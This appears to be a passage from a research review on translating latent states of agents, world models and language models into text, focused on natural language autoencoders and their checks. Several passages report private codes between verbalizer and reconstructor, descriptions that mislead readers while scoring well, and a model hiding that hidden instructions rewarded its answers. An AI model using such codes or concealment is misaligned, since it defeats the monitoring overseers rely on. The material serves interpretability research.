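The agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid but sees only a 5-by-5 window of it. Objects turn into other objects when the agent brings them together or handles them. The agent is not told the rules for these changes or the goal, and it receives a single reward at the end of an episode if it has reached the goal.

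The text has five lines and always contains 90 tokens. The template's wording is fixed, so only 24 tokens vary. The examples below are invented but follow the template.

| Line | Example | Where the training label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Position | I am at position 3 5 facing east. | The simulator's record of the agent's location |
| Goal | The goal is near purple square. | The rules of the task |
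| Subgoal | The subgoal is to hold yellow key. | A plan that a program works out backwards from the goal |
| Action | My previous action was forward. It made me closer. | The action taken, and the change in the agent's own estimate of future reward |
| Inventory | Inventory is empty. | The simulator's record of what the agent holds |

The loss is the average of −ln p over all 90 tokens, added to the usual reinforcement-learning loss with λ = 1. This average is a poor guide to whether the text is correct, because a head that had memorised only the template would get 66 of the 90 tokens (73%) right. A useful accuracy figure would cover only the slots that vary, but Nasir and colleagues report rewards and probe results, not how often the traces were correct.

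STRAT was compared with an otherwise identical agent on 60 tasks, 15 at each of four difficulty levels. Each version was trained from ten random starting points.

| Difficulty | What the task requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reach or hold an object that is already on the grid | Both agents solve the tasks |
| Medium | Create the object first, then reach or hold it | STRAT does better on all 15 |
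| Hard | Create an object and place it beside another | STRAT does better on 40%, and neither agent solves the rest |
| Hardest | Line up two objects at an earlier step | Neither agent solves the tasks |

The trace helps most at intermediate difficulty, where the agent without it often fails. On two medium tasks, agents trained on only the position and action lines did well, while agents trained on only the goal and subgoal lines, which a supervisor would most want to read, did badly.

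#### Does the trace report beliefs?

There is a reasonable argument that the trace reflects information in z, because the head has access only to z, which the policy also uses. The agent can't see the whole grid, so if the trace keeps giving the right coordinates as the agent moves, z must contain something about the agent's location. Nasir and colleagues also trained separate probes on z and measured how many bits the probes needed to encode a fact's labels as they learned from increasing amounts of data. Facts that are easier to extract need fewer bits. By this measure, STRAT's latent state made it much easier to tell whether the target was in view and which subgoal the agent had reached. Part of that advantage may come from STRAT's greater success, since an agent that never gets past the first step has little opportunity to represent the later ones.

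The labels are the main difficulty. Four of the five lines describe the true situation or the action taken. If the agent is heading for a blue ball because it wrongly associates the ball with reward, the training label still gives the purple square as the goal. Like the simulator labels in the vault example, these labels reward truthful answers rather than honest reports of the agent's own beliefs and goals.

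The goal line may not depend on z at all. The results include a separate learning curve for each task, which suggests that Nasir and colleagues trained a new agent on each one. If so, the goal stayed the same throughout training, and the head could have learned to print it without using the latent state. This would also help explain why the goal and subgoal lines had so little effect on their own.

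Only the progress label comes from the agent's own estimates. It uses the *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state. If the agent turns away from the purple square to fetch a key, it gets farther from the square, but the critic's estimate may rise from 0.42 to 0.45. If that rise exceeds a small threshold, as it does here, the label is "closer". The label is the same even if the critic is wrong about the key, so the head learns to report the agent's mistake. An engineer would want this from an account of the agent's beliefs, although the critic only helps to train the policy and doesn't choose the actions. Replacing this label with a measure of distance made little difference to performance, so a designer who looked only at the rewards would have no reason to keep it.

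The policy doesn't use the text. Nasir and colleagues note that auxiliary heads don't affect how an agent acts after training, so removing the head at that point wouldn't change its actions. The policy may still depend on what z contains, but none of their experiments changes that content and records what the agent does. Removing a line from the training text is a different test because it produces a different agent.

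*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* includes an intervention experiment, which STRAT lacks. In Sokoban levels that contained a shortcut, the researchers edited the agent's internal state along the directions their probes had learned. The agent then formed and carried out a worse plan, as expected if the probes had found the plan it was using. With STRAT, one could edit z until the subgoal line changed from the yellow key to a blue ball, then check which object the agent went to.

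### Labels from a captioning model

STRAT needs a simulator that can supply the text. Kondoh and Kanezaki (2025), in *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction*, take the labels from a captioning model instead. The agent must find an object in a building by its sound, which may stop before the agent arrives. While learning to navigate, the agent also learns to predict the captioning model's description of where it has just been. This raised its success rate from 31.6% to 37.4% for sounds it had heard in training and from 24.7% to 31.4% for new ones. With each of six other auxiliary targets, including the next image and the location of the goal, the success rate on new sounds was at most 25.7%.

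The policy and the text generator share most of their weights, which Kondoh and Kanezaki expect to make the descriptions more faithful. When the two shared all three decoder layers instead of two, the navigation success rate on familiar sounds fell from 37.4% to 30.2%. Kondoh and Kanezaki conclude that navigation trades off against faithfulness, but this assumes that sharing more layers makes the text more faithful, which can't be determined from success rates.

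In one failed episode, the agent stopped too far from the target chair and produced the words "wait near the couch". Kondoh and Kanezaki infer that it had judged itself close enough. But the captioner had learned from instructions for a task that counts stopping within 3 metres as success, and this task requires 1 metre. So "near" may reflect the captioner's standard rather than the agent's judgement. Alternatively, the agent may have learned the looser standard from the captions and stopped early because of it, as Kondoh and Kanezaki suspect of such failures in general. In that case, the text would correctly describe the agent's judgement because training on the captions had caused the error.

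Some agents were also trained to describe what to do next. Their training labels described the shortest path to the goal, not the path the agent was going to take, so the resulting text is closer to advice than to a statement of intent. The captions can also contain confabulations. For example, agents sometimes mentioned stairs in corridors that had none, because corridors in the training data often contained stairs.

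### Dynalang predicts what it will see and hear

Lin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, add the language loss to a world model. Their agent, Dynalang, extends DreamerV3. At each step it receives a camera image and one token of text, which might belong to an instruction, a hint or a remark about the room:

1. An encoder compresses the image and the token into a single latent state.
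2. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.
3. Decoders reconstruct the image and the token from the latent state, and predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

The errors from all the decoders are added together and all shape the latent state, so the world model learns to connect words with what the agent sees. In one example, the agent had seen plates on a kitchen counter. When it later received the words "the plates are in the", the model predicted "kitchen" as the most likely next word.

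Such a model predicts what someone will say. In Dynalang's simulated home, a program generates the remarks from the true state of the rooms, so the model's prediction also indicates where it represents the plates as being. If the speaker were often mistaken, a good world model would learn to predict the mistakes, much as the human simulator in the vault example reproduces what a viewer would conclude.

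The policy learns from imagined rollouts of 15 steps, during which Lin and colleagues run neither the image decoder nor the language decoder. Words decoded from the rollouts afterwards would not have affected what the policy learned, just as images decoded from DreamerV3's rollouts would not have.

In a further experiment, Dynalang produced language of its own. The agent is in a room with an object in each of the four corners. The objects stay in place, but their colours change after every question. The agent receives a question such as "what color is the ball?" and, after a pause, the environment provides the answer. The agent can output one of 15 tokens at each step, and gets a reward of 1 if it produces the right colour at the same moment as the environment. The penalty is 0.1 for a wrong colour and 0.01 for speaking at any other time. The agent can see only part of the room, so it has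 to go and look at the object. With training, it learned to walk to the ball and output "it is blue".

The agent can't know the colour until it has looked, which is a good sign that its answer comes from the latent state. The policy also chooses the answer as an action, so no separate translator could have supplied it. But the agent learned to speak only because naming colours correctly earned reward, and it has no way to report where it is going or what it expects to happen there.

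Lin and colleagues then increased the vocabulary to 10,000 tokens by adding dummy tokens, and the agent no longer learned to answer. It learned again when they penalised it for choosing tokens to which the world model assigned a low probability of coming next. Predicting other people's language thus enabled the agent to learn to speak with a large vocabulary, although only a few of the tokens were useful in this room.

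A language loss can also enable a model to produce text without improving its behaviour much. Retraining *Orca* without the question-answering loss removed its ability to produce text, but lowered its robot-control score only from 32.4 to 30.9. Training with question answering alone gave a score of 10.2. Both higher-scoring versions still learned from written descriptions of events, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language as a whole. It does suggest that a model's ability to answer questions is weak evidence of how much the answers matter to the robot's movements.

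### Answers that choose the action

*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) separates predictions that only shape a policy during training from predictions that the policy needs to act. The explanations of Lampinen and colleagues and the STRAT trace are the first kind. Connecting a head's output to the policy won't necessarily change that. *Wiring Matters* describes a connection whose weights start at zero. If the policy can already solve the task without the extra input, the weights may never grow, in which case the input has no effect when the robot acts.

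The semantic world models of Berg and colleagues avoid this problem because the planner relies only on predicted answers. The model is a version of PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter VLM. It receives the current image, a candidate series of actions and a question about what will be true after those actions, such as "Is the red star touching the blue cube?" Training minimises −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A program writes the questions and answers from the simulator's record of each future state.

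A task consists of questions Q_i, desired answers A_i and weights W_i. In its basic form, the score of an action series a from the current image S is

V(S, a) = Σ W_i · p(A_i | S, a, Q_i)

To push a red pentagon to a blue moon, the planner asks whether the two blocks will be touching, with a weight of 0.8, and whether they will be closer together, with a weight of 0.2. It wants "yes" to both. Suppose the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

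| Plan | "Yes" to touching | "Yes" to closer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.26 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.62 |

Plan B scores higher because of the first question. In practice, the planner applies the questions to both the whole series and its first part, which favours plans that succeed sooner. On harder tasks, it starts with a plan from an ordinary robot policy and adjusts the actions step by step to raise the score.

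This planning produced the gains mentioned in connection with FOREWARN, with average success rates of 81.6% on pushing tasks and 76.0% on stacking tasks. Berg and colleagues also tested an alternative in which a video model generates frames of the future and the semantic world model answers the same questions about those frames. That version averaged 45% on pushing and 47% on stacking, so generating frames first seems to lose information the planner needs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because generating frames was so slow that the video-based planner could try relatively few plans.

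The answers were right 92.9% of the time for pushing scenes and 96.9% for stacking scenes, and about 88% of the time when the blocks or the background were unfamiliar. The planner also worked with new wordings of its questions. On three pushing tasks, it succeeded in 72 to 86% of attempts with new wordings and 72 to 88% with familiar ones. On multi-stage tasks, its success rate averaged 56% with human-written questions and 50% with questions from OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

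An engineer with the questions and probabilities can see exactly why plan B beat plan A, so the answers are faithful in the stronger sense about the choice between plans. But they don't show why the model expected contact. As in the vault example, there is also a risk that a planner that keeps adjusting actions to make "yes" more probable may find actions for which the model is wrongly confident. The success rates include any such failures but don't count them separately.

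### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

The readable systems in this section owe much of their readability to their narrow output. STRAT has a vocabulary of 102 tokens, and the semantic world models answer yes or no to ten types of question about pushing and six about stacking. A program can check such output by comparing each slot of a trace with the simulator, or each answer with the outcome, so nobody has to judge whether a vague sentence was close enough. Narrow output also leaves less room for confabulation than the freer captions that mentioned stairs.

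However, the text can describe only what its designers anticipated. A STRAT trace can't show that the agent is avoiding an object, or that it is uncertain which of two objects it needs. A designer could recover some of the uncertainty by displaying the head's probabilities, for example 0.5 for the key and 0.4 for the ball, instead of only the most likely word. For the robot that serves a guest, the questions about grasping and contact would establish that the gripper will hold the mug, but whether its fingers will be in the water is a new kind of question. Berg and colleagues tested new wordings and new scenes, but their results don't show how well the model answers kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. They leave richer, open-ended answers to future work.

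Someone also has to supply correct labels for everything the vocabulary covers. Berg and colleagues tried replacing the simulator with Google's Gemini, which correctly answered 87 to 92% of questions about simulated and real scenes. A model trained on such answers might also learn Gemini's systematic errors.

Zidan and colleagues describe world models that replace the vector with written predictions of future states, which people can read and correct directly. But a description such as "the gripper holds the mug" omits how firmly the gripper holds it, so a planner that receives only the description can't account for grip strength. A language loss on a vector is less restrictive because the vector can keep information that the text omits.

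Information that the explanations omit can still guide the agent. When Lampinen and colleagues left colour out of the explanations, their agents mostly stopped choosing by colour, but the explained feature was enough to earn full reward in that setting. If using an omitted feature increases the reward, training still encourages the agent to use it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that some problems may have no simple explanation, and that forcing a system to follow one could make the system worse. They expect their method to do less harm because the agent doesn't have to use its explanations, but this also lets the agent act on features that the explanations never mention.

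## Natural language autoencoders: checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Researchers have tested descriptions of latent states more rigorously in language models than in robots or game-playing agents, so much of the best evidence about how these descriptions go wrong comes from language models. A language model reads and writes text, but internally it computes with vectors called *activations*, one for each token at each layer. A description of an activation is easier to check than a description of a robot's latent state, because researchers can compare it with the text the model was reading.

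### From vector to text and back

Most translators learn from descriptions that a person or a program has already written. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues instead train a translator on how well an activation can be rebuilt from its description. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two networks, which both start as copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The reconstructor plays the role of the listener in belief matching between agents, but it has to recover the vector itself rather than draw a conclusion from the message.

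Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate:

1. The language model reads ordinary text, and the experimenters record its activation at one token. For Anthropic's Claude models, they mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The activation takes the place of that token's usual input, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets.
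3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads the snippets. A learned affine map turns its final activation into the estimate.
4. Ordinary regression corrects the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with small reconstruction errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. For example, if the average squared distance is 0.5 and the error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that returned the mean for every text would score 0.

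The networks trained badly when they started as plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a token and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. Both networks then train on these summaries, paired with the real activations. Variance explained is usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and joint training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

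The warm start also keeps the text readable, as does a penalty for drifting too far from its style. The reconstruction error doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up.

### Anthropic's checks

The Alignment Research Center warned that a translator rewarded for helping another system could hide a code in its choice of words. To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their snippets and translated them into French. The variance explained dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording or order. But these changes preserve meaning, so they wouldn't expose two networks that consistently used a false statement to stand for something else.

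Next they had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and judge whether the original text supported them. They then deleted individual claims. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting an on-topic false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

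To test whether the described content affects behaviour, the experimenters used a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The experimenters changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the experimenters added the difference between them to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the "mouse" description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

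The added vector may have only made the word "mouse" more likely, without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but hidden instructions reward even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gives an even number without mentioning the reward. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They conclude that the description captures the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, since either would respond to the edit in the same way. Their objection seems right, but the experiment still links the text to the model's behaviour more directly than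 most tests of robot translators.

The verbalizers confabulated, making false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions got better. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes. They could measure errors only in claims about the input, because claims about what the model is planning can't be checked against a text.

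Unreliable descriptions can still be a useful source of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the engineers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

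### Activation Oracles and the text-only baseline

An *Activation Oracle*, a supervised relative of the NLA, is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers, like the question decoder in Das and colleagues' simulated room. A user can ask it a specific question, but the oracle can also use that question to guess the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles confidently invented answers. An NLA receives no question, so its mention of Russian was stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" would have been.

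Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether such methods need the activations. They tested two earlier methods, not NLAs. In both, a second language model describes the activations of the first. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the second model's prompt without training that model further. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about the activations, as an Activation Oracle does.

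As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave a language model the original text and the question, but no activations. A typical question was what currency a country uses. The table shows average accuracy across six kinds of question.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method has extracted anything from the activations beyond the input text. Li and colleagues also trained the first model, but not the second, on biographies of invented people, with invented foods, sports and countries. Neither method recovered a single fact, although the first model had learned them. They then reversed the roles, so that only the second model had learned the invented facts. The activations now came from a model without those facts, so a faithful translator would have scored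 zero, but accuracy ranged from 12 to 50%. The second model was answering from its own knowledge, as a translator for the cup robot might write "handle" because it has learned about mugs.

NLAs have passed one test of this kind. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. The model received either the text or an NLA's descriptions of its activations at four to eight points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the request.

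The descriptions thus conveyed something that the model could not report when given the text, which is good evidence that they offer more than the text-only baseline. But the verbalizer might still have inferred the century from an activation that contained only traces of an old-fashioned style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle make inferences beyond what the activation encodes.

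### Good reconstructions of bad descriptions

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand a description correctly. Suppose the cup robot had an NLA. Now swap the words "handle" and "rim" in everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor swap them back before it rebuilds the state. If V is the verbalizer and σ is the swap, the new pair computes

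(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

Every rebuilt vector and the score stay the same, but a person who reads "handle" now believes the opposite of what the original description conveyed. The proof shows that the score can't rule out such swaps, but not that training produces them.

An experiment that Denamganaï cites shows that training can leave much of the text wrong. Researchers deliberately warm-started an NLA on implausible descriptions. After training, its variance explained was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. But a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, which is also very low. So the warm start still strongly affects what the descriptions claim after training, even though it barely affects the score.

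In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) investigates how a mostly false description can rebuild a vector so well, using a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

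The score held steady under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstructor was using the general subject of the text. Linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than they recovered the subject. Most of the missing details therefore seem to be absent from the activation, in which case a verbalizer that supplies them is confabulating.

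Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on template stories, where the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Swapping in a reconstructor that hadn't trained with that verbalizer exposed the codes. Reconstruction depended on the coded wording in 53 to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in 8 to 23% with the new one, which still depended on true claims. Anthropic's paraphrase test would probably miss codes like these, because a paraphrase of a false statement makes the same false claim.

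Private codes are not the main problem in the larger NLAs that Denamganaï tested. For each of about 90 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts, then altered one or two claims in each to produce up to eight false rivals. A judge, also a language model, had to pick the true account using only the NLA's description. Some rivals look wrong even without evidence, so Denamganaï also gave the judge a description of a different conversation and used the judge's score on that test as the floor. If the floor is 0.56 and the judge scores 0.615 with the right description, the gain is 0.055 out of a possible 0.44, or about 12%.

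That was the actual gain for Qwen2.5-7B, and the gain for Gemma-3-12B was about 25%. The same judge gained 92 to 100% when it read the conversation itself. An Activation Oracle did no better than the NLA, gaining 19% on Gemma, though Denamganaï only asked it to describe the text, which it wasn't trained to do. For Qwen, a reconstructor from another NLA family, which shared no private code, did no worse at this task than the original.

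The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74% for Qwen. This difference makes sense given the training objective. A description must contain enough information for the reconstructor to distinguish the activation from others it has learned to produce, but training never requires the reconstructor to reject a similar description that is false in one detail. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a sentence can identify a state without correctly describing what the state does.

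A reward for accuracy can reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA for 500 steps, then added 50 more in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This substantially raised the accuracy of the claims the judge could check. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The reward also can't be applied to claims about the model's thinking, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to trust.

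Dingeto suggests changing the language model instead, by training it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the small models, this removed the private codes and made descriptions of those facts almost always true. In a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, a new verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly only 44 to 46% of the time. Like an auxiliary loss on a robot's latent state, this training produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to inspect an existing one.

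### Did the pressure change the answer?

A supervisor often wants to know why a model gave an answer, the third question about the cup robot. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked two open models survey questions with and without pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. The pressure had worked if the answer changed to the suggested option. Sood then trained simple word-counting classifiers on the NLA's descriptions to recover three facts about each trial. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

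| Fact about the trial | Score from the descriptions |
|---|---|
| Which option the pressure favoured | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Which option the model chose | at least 0.98 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

The descriptions contain the pressure and the answer but very little about the link between them. Linear probes on the same activations recovered the link better, by 0.06 to 0.28, so the activations contained some of the missing information. Word counts can miss a subtle statement, so part of the difference may come from the classifier.

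Sood also tested whether training rewards the verbalizer for reporting the link. On a separate set of trials, Sood added a sentence to each description that correctly stated whether the user's opinion had moved the model. This improved the reconstruction no more than adding the opposite claim did. If such a sentence doesn't help rebuild the activation, reconstruction training won't teach the verbalizer to write it.

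Denamganaï got a similar result with hints in multiple-choice questions. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. In Bazzani and Mossing's version, the judge's accuracy at deciding whether a hint had caused the answer stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. They suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. The probes suggest that the activations do contain this information in the models that Sood and Denamganaï tested.

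Longer training can make the descriptions less useful. As Bazzani and Mossing continued training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or a plausible method behind a mathematical answer. They suggest that details useful for rebuilding the vector gradually displace details useful to an auditor. A verbalizer could also satisfy the training objective by repeating the text the model just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions sometimes quoted sentences from that text word for word, though such quotes didn't dominate. High variance explained is therefore weak evidence that a description contains anything about the model's own processing.

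### What a world model would need

As of early December 2026, there was no known NLA for a vision, robot or game-playing network. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) is the closest work. It connects a language model to the internal vectors of an expert chess network and trains it with questions about chess concepts. The language model then analyses the positions after its best candidate moves, combines the results into an explanation of the current position and learns to produce that explanation directly. Over seven rounds, its Elo rating rose from 1782 to 2697. But no second network rebuilds the chess network's vectors from the text. Because the language model does so much analysis of its own, its explanations could be excellent chess commentary without describing what the expert network represented.

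To build an NLA for a world model such as DreamerV3, a designer would first need a verbalizer. For a language model, the verbalizer can be a copy of the model trained to describe its activations. A world model doesn't produce text, so an outside language model would have to read its states through an adapter, as in FOREWARN. Li and colleagues' results suggest that an outside model would be much less accurate. When they trained a Ministral model to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on currency questions was 0%, compared with 79% for a copy of Llama, and it didn't exceed 20% on any kind of question. FOREWARN worked with a single linear layer and some fine-tuning, but it had human narrations to learn from and only a few outcomes to distinguish.

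In an NLA, the reconstructor is part of the original model, so it already produces roughly the right kind of activations when given text. A world model usually has no text input, so a designer would also have to train a separate network to turn sentences into latent states. GenRL's connector, which predicts latent states from the embedding of an instruction, is a partial precedent.

The warm start is harder, because a world model has no preceding text for another model to summarise. The designer would need captions from human annotators, a simulator or a VLM that watches decoded frames, and all of these can differ from what the world model predicted. Training on reconstruction would probably remove phrases that carry no information about the state, but it might keep a false phrase that reliably accompanies a certain kind of state. For example, if the description says "grasps the handle" whenever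 the arm approaches low, the reconstructor could learn to use that phrase as a label for a low approach.

Squared error also gives weight to whatever varies most, whether or not it matters to the robot. In an invented example, suppose that the positions of the arm and the objects account for most of the variation in the latent states, and that contact between the fingers and the handle accounts for 1%. A description that captured everything except contact would explain 99% of the variance but omit what an engineer most wants to know about a grasp. A designer could instead feed the original and rebuilt states to the robot's planner and penalise any difference in how it scores them. The text would then have to preserve what affects the planner's scores, though this penalty would not prevent a private code.

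A planner's choice depends on how the imagined futures differ, so describing the difference between two latent states might be more useful than describing each state separately. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this with language models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave an NLA the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, and the NLA's text revealed the word in most cases.

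An NLA for a world model would also make it easier to test narrations like FOREWARN's by moving the imagined gripper from the handle to the rim. The experimenter could change "handle" to "rim" in the description, rebuild a state from each version, and add the difference to the predicted state, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit and the mouse. They wouldn't need to know which numbers in the state to change. If the robot then chose another plan, that would be evidence that its choice depended on the described grasp. If it kept the same plan, the result would be hard to interpret, because the edit might have failed to change the grasp.

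## Separate translators and agents that explain themselves

An engineer can attach a translator to a finished robot or train the robot to write its own reasons. The verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder is a separate translator, while STRAT and Lampinen and colleagues' agents produce text themselves. Research on self-driving cars includes both designs.

### Explanations tied to a car's attention

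*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes *introspective explanations*, which draw on a controller's internal state, from *rationalisations*, which justify its behaviour after the fact. The paper's controller learned to imitate human drivers from dashboard video. It divides each view into 240 regions and gives each an *attention weight*, which scales the region's contribution to the predicted acceleration and change of course.

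They trained the controller, froze it, and then trained a network to describe what the car was doing and why. They built three versions of this network:

- The strongly aligned version receives the scene only through the controller's attention weights.
- The weakly aligned version has its own attention weights, and training penalises their KL divergence from the controller's.
- The rationalising version has its own attention weights and no penalty.

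Every version also receives the controller's output, so it can at least report what the car did. The training text came from people who watched 77 hours of human driving and described what each driver did and why, as a driving instructor might. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are observers' rationalisations, and that nobody can supply the controller's real reasons.

Judges rated the explanations for 250 clips. An explanation counted as correct if at least two of three judges accepted it.

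| Version | Correct explanations |
|---|---|
| Weakly aligned | 66.0% (165 clips) |
| Rationalising | 64.0% (160 clips) |
| Strongly aligned | 62.4% (156 clips) |

Differences this small could easily be chance, but the version most closely linked to the controller did not score highest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also attends to places where, for example, a stop sign could be, and that these regions confuse the explanation network. If the controller attends to an empty corner before the car drives on, a faithful explanation might mention the corner, but a judge who sees nothing there has little reason to accept it.

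The weakly aligned version scored 69.5 on CIDEr-D, a measure of overlap with the annotators' text, and the rationalising version scored 62.0. Part of this gain came from the controller, which Kim and colleagues had trained to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. That training also raised the controller's average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared. Without it, the weakly aligned version scored 64.2. A frozen controller may therefore still have been designed partly to make it easier to explain.

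Both the ratings and the overlap scores measure plausibility. One clip offers slight evidence that the aligned versions' explanations may also reflect what the controller used. The controller attended to the car in front, and the aligned versions explained that this car was moving slowly, while the rationalising version wrote that the car was turning right. But attention doesn't show what information the controller took from the car in front, and no experiment removed that car to see whether the controller would speed up.

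### Rationales learned from people playing Frogger

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, aim to generate what a person might have said after making the agent's move. They state that such a rationale need not reveal the agent's true decision process. *Rationalization* (2017), an earlier paper on the same game, describes the goal as explaining behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior".

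The game is Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs. Sixty people played it, and after every move the game paused for ten seconds while the player explained the move aloud. This produced more than 2,000 explained moves. A network then learned to generate similar explanations from the state of the board, the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left.

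These inputs don't include anything the agent computed, such as its estimate of how good each move was. Two agents that made the same move on the same board for different reasons would get the same rationale. The network is thus a human simulator like the one in the vault example, though its designers chose this openly.

Ehsan and colleagues trained one version on a 7-by-7 window around the frog, which is about as much as a learning agent needs to play well, and another on the whole board. They asked 65 people to compare the results. People preferred the whole-board rationales by 48 to 15 when asked which version gave them more confidence in the agent, by 46 to 17 for a robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected. Many liked the signs of long-term planning.

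The moves in this study came from human players, who could see the whole board. If a designer used the same ratings to choose rationales for an agent that sees only the window, the designer would pick text about distant logs that the agent had never seen. This is an inference from the preference that the study measured.

### When the robot writes before it acts

A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a VLM extended to output motor commands. Some VLA models write a few sentences of reasoning before they act, and the part that produces the action can use them as input. The sentences could therefore help cause the action, which is impossible for text that a separate network writes afterwards.

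Whether they are causes seems to depend on the model and the task. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that restoring the correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate a robot policy had lost.

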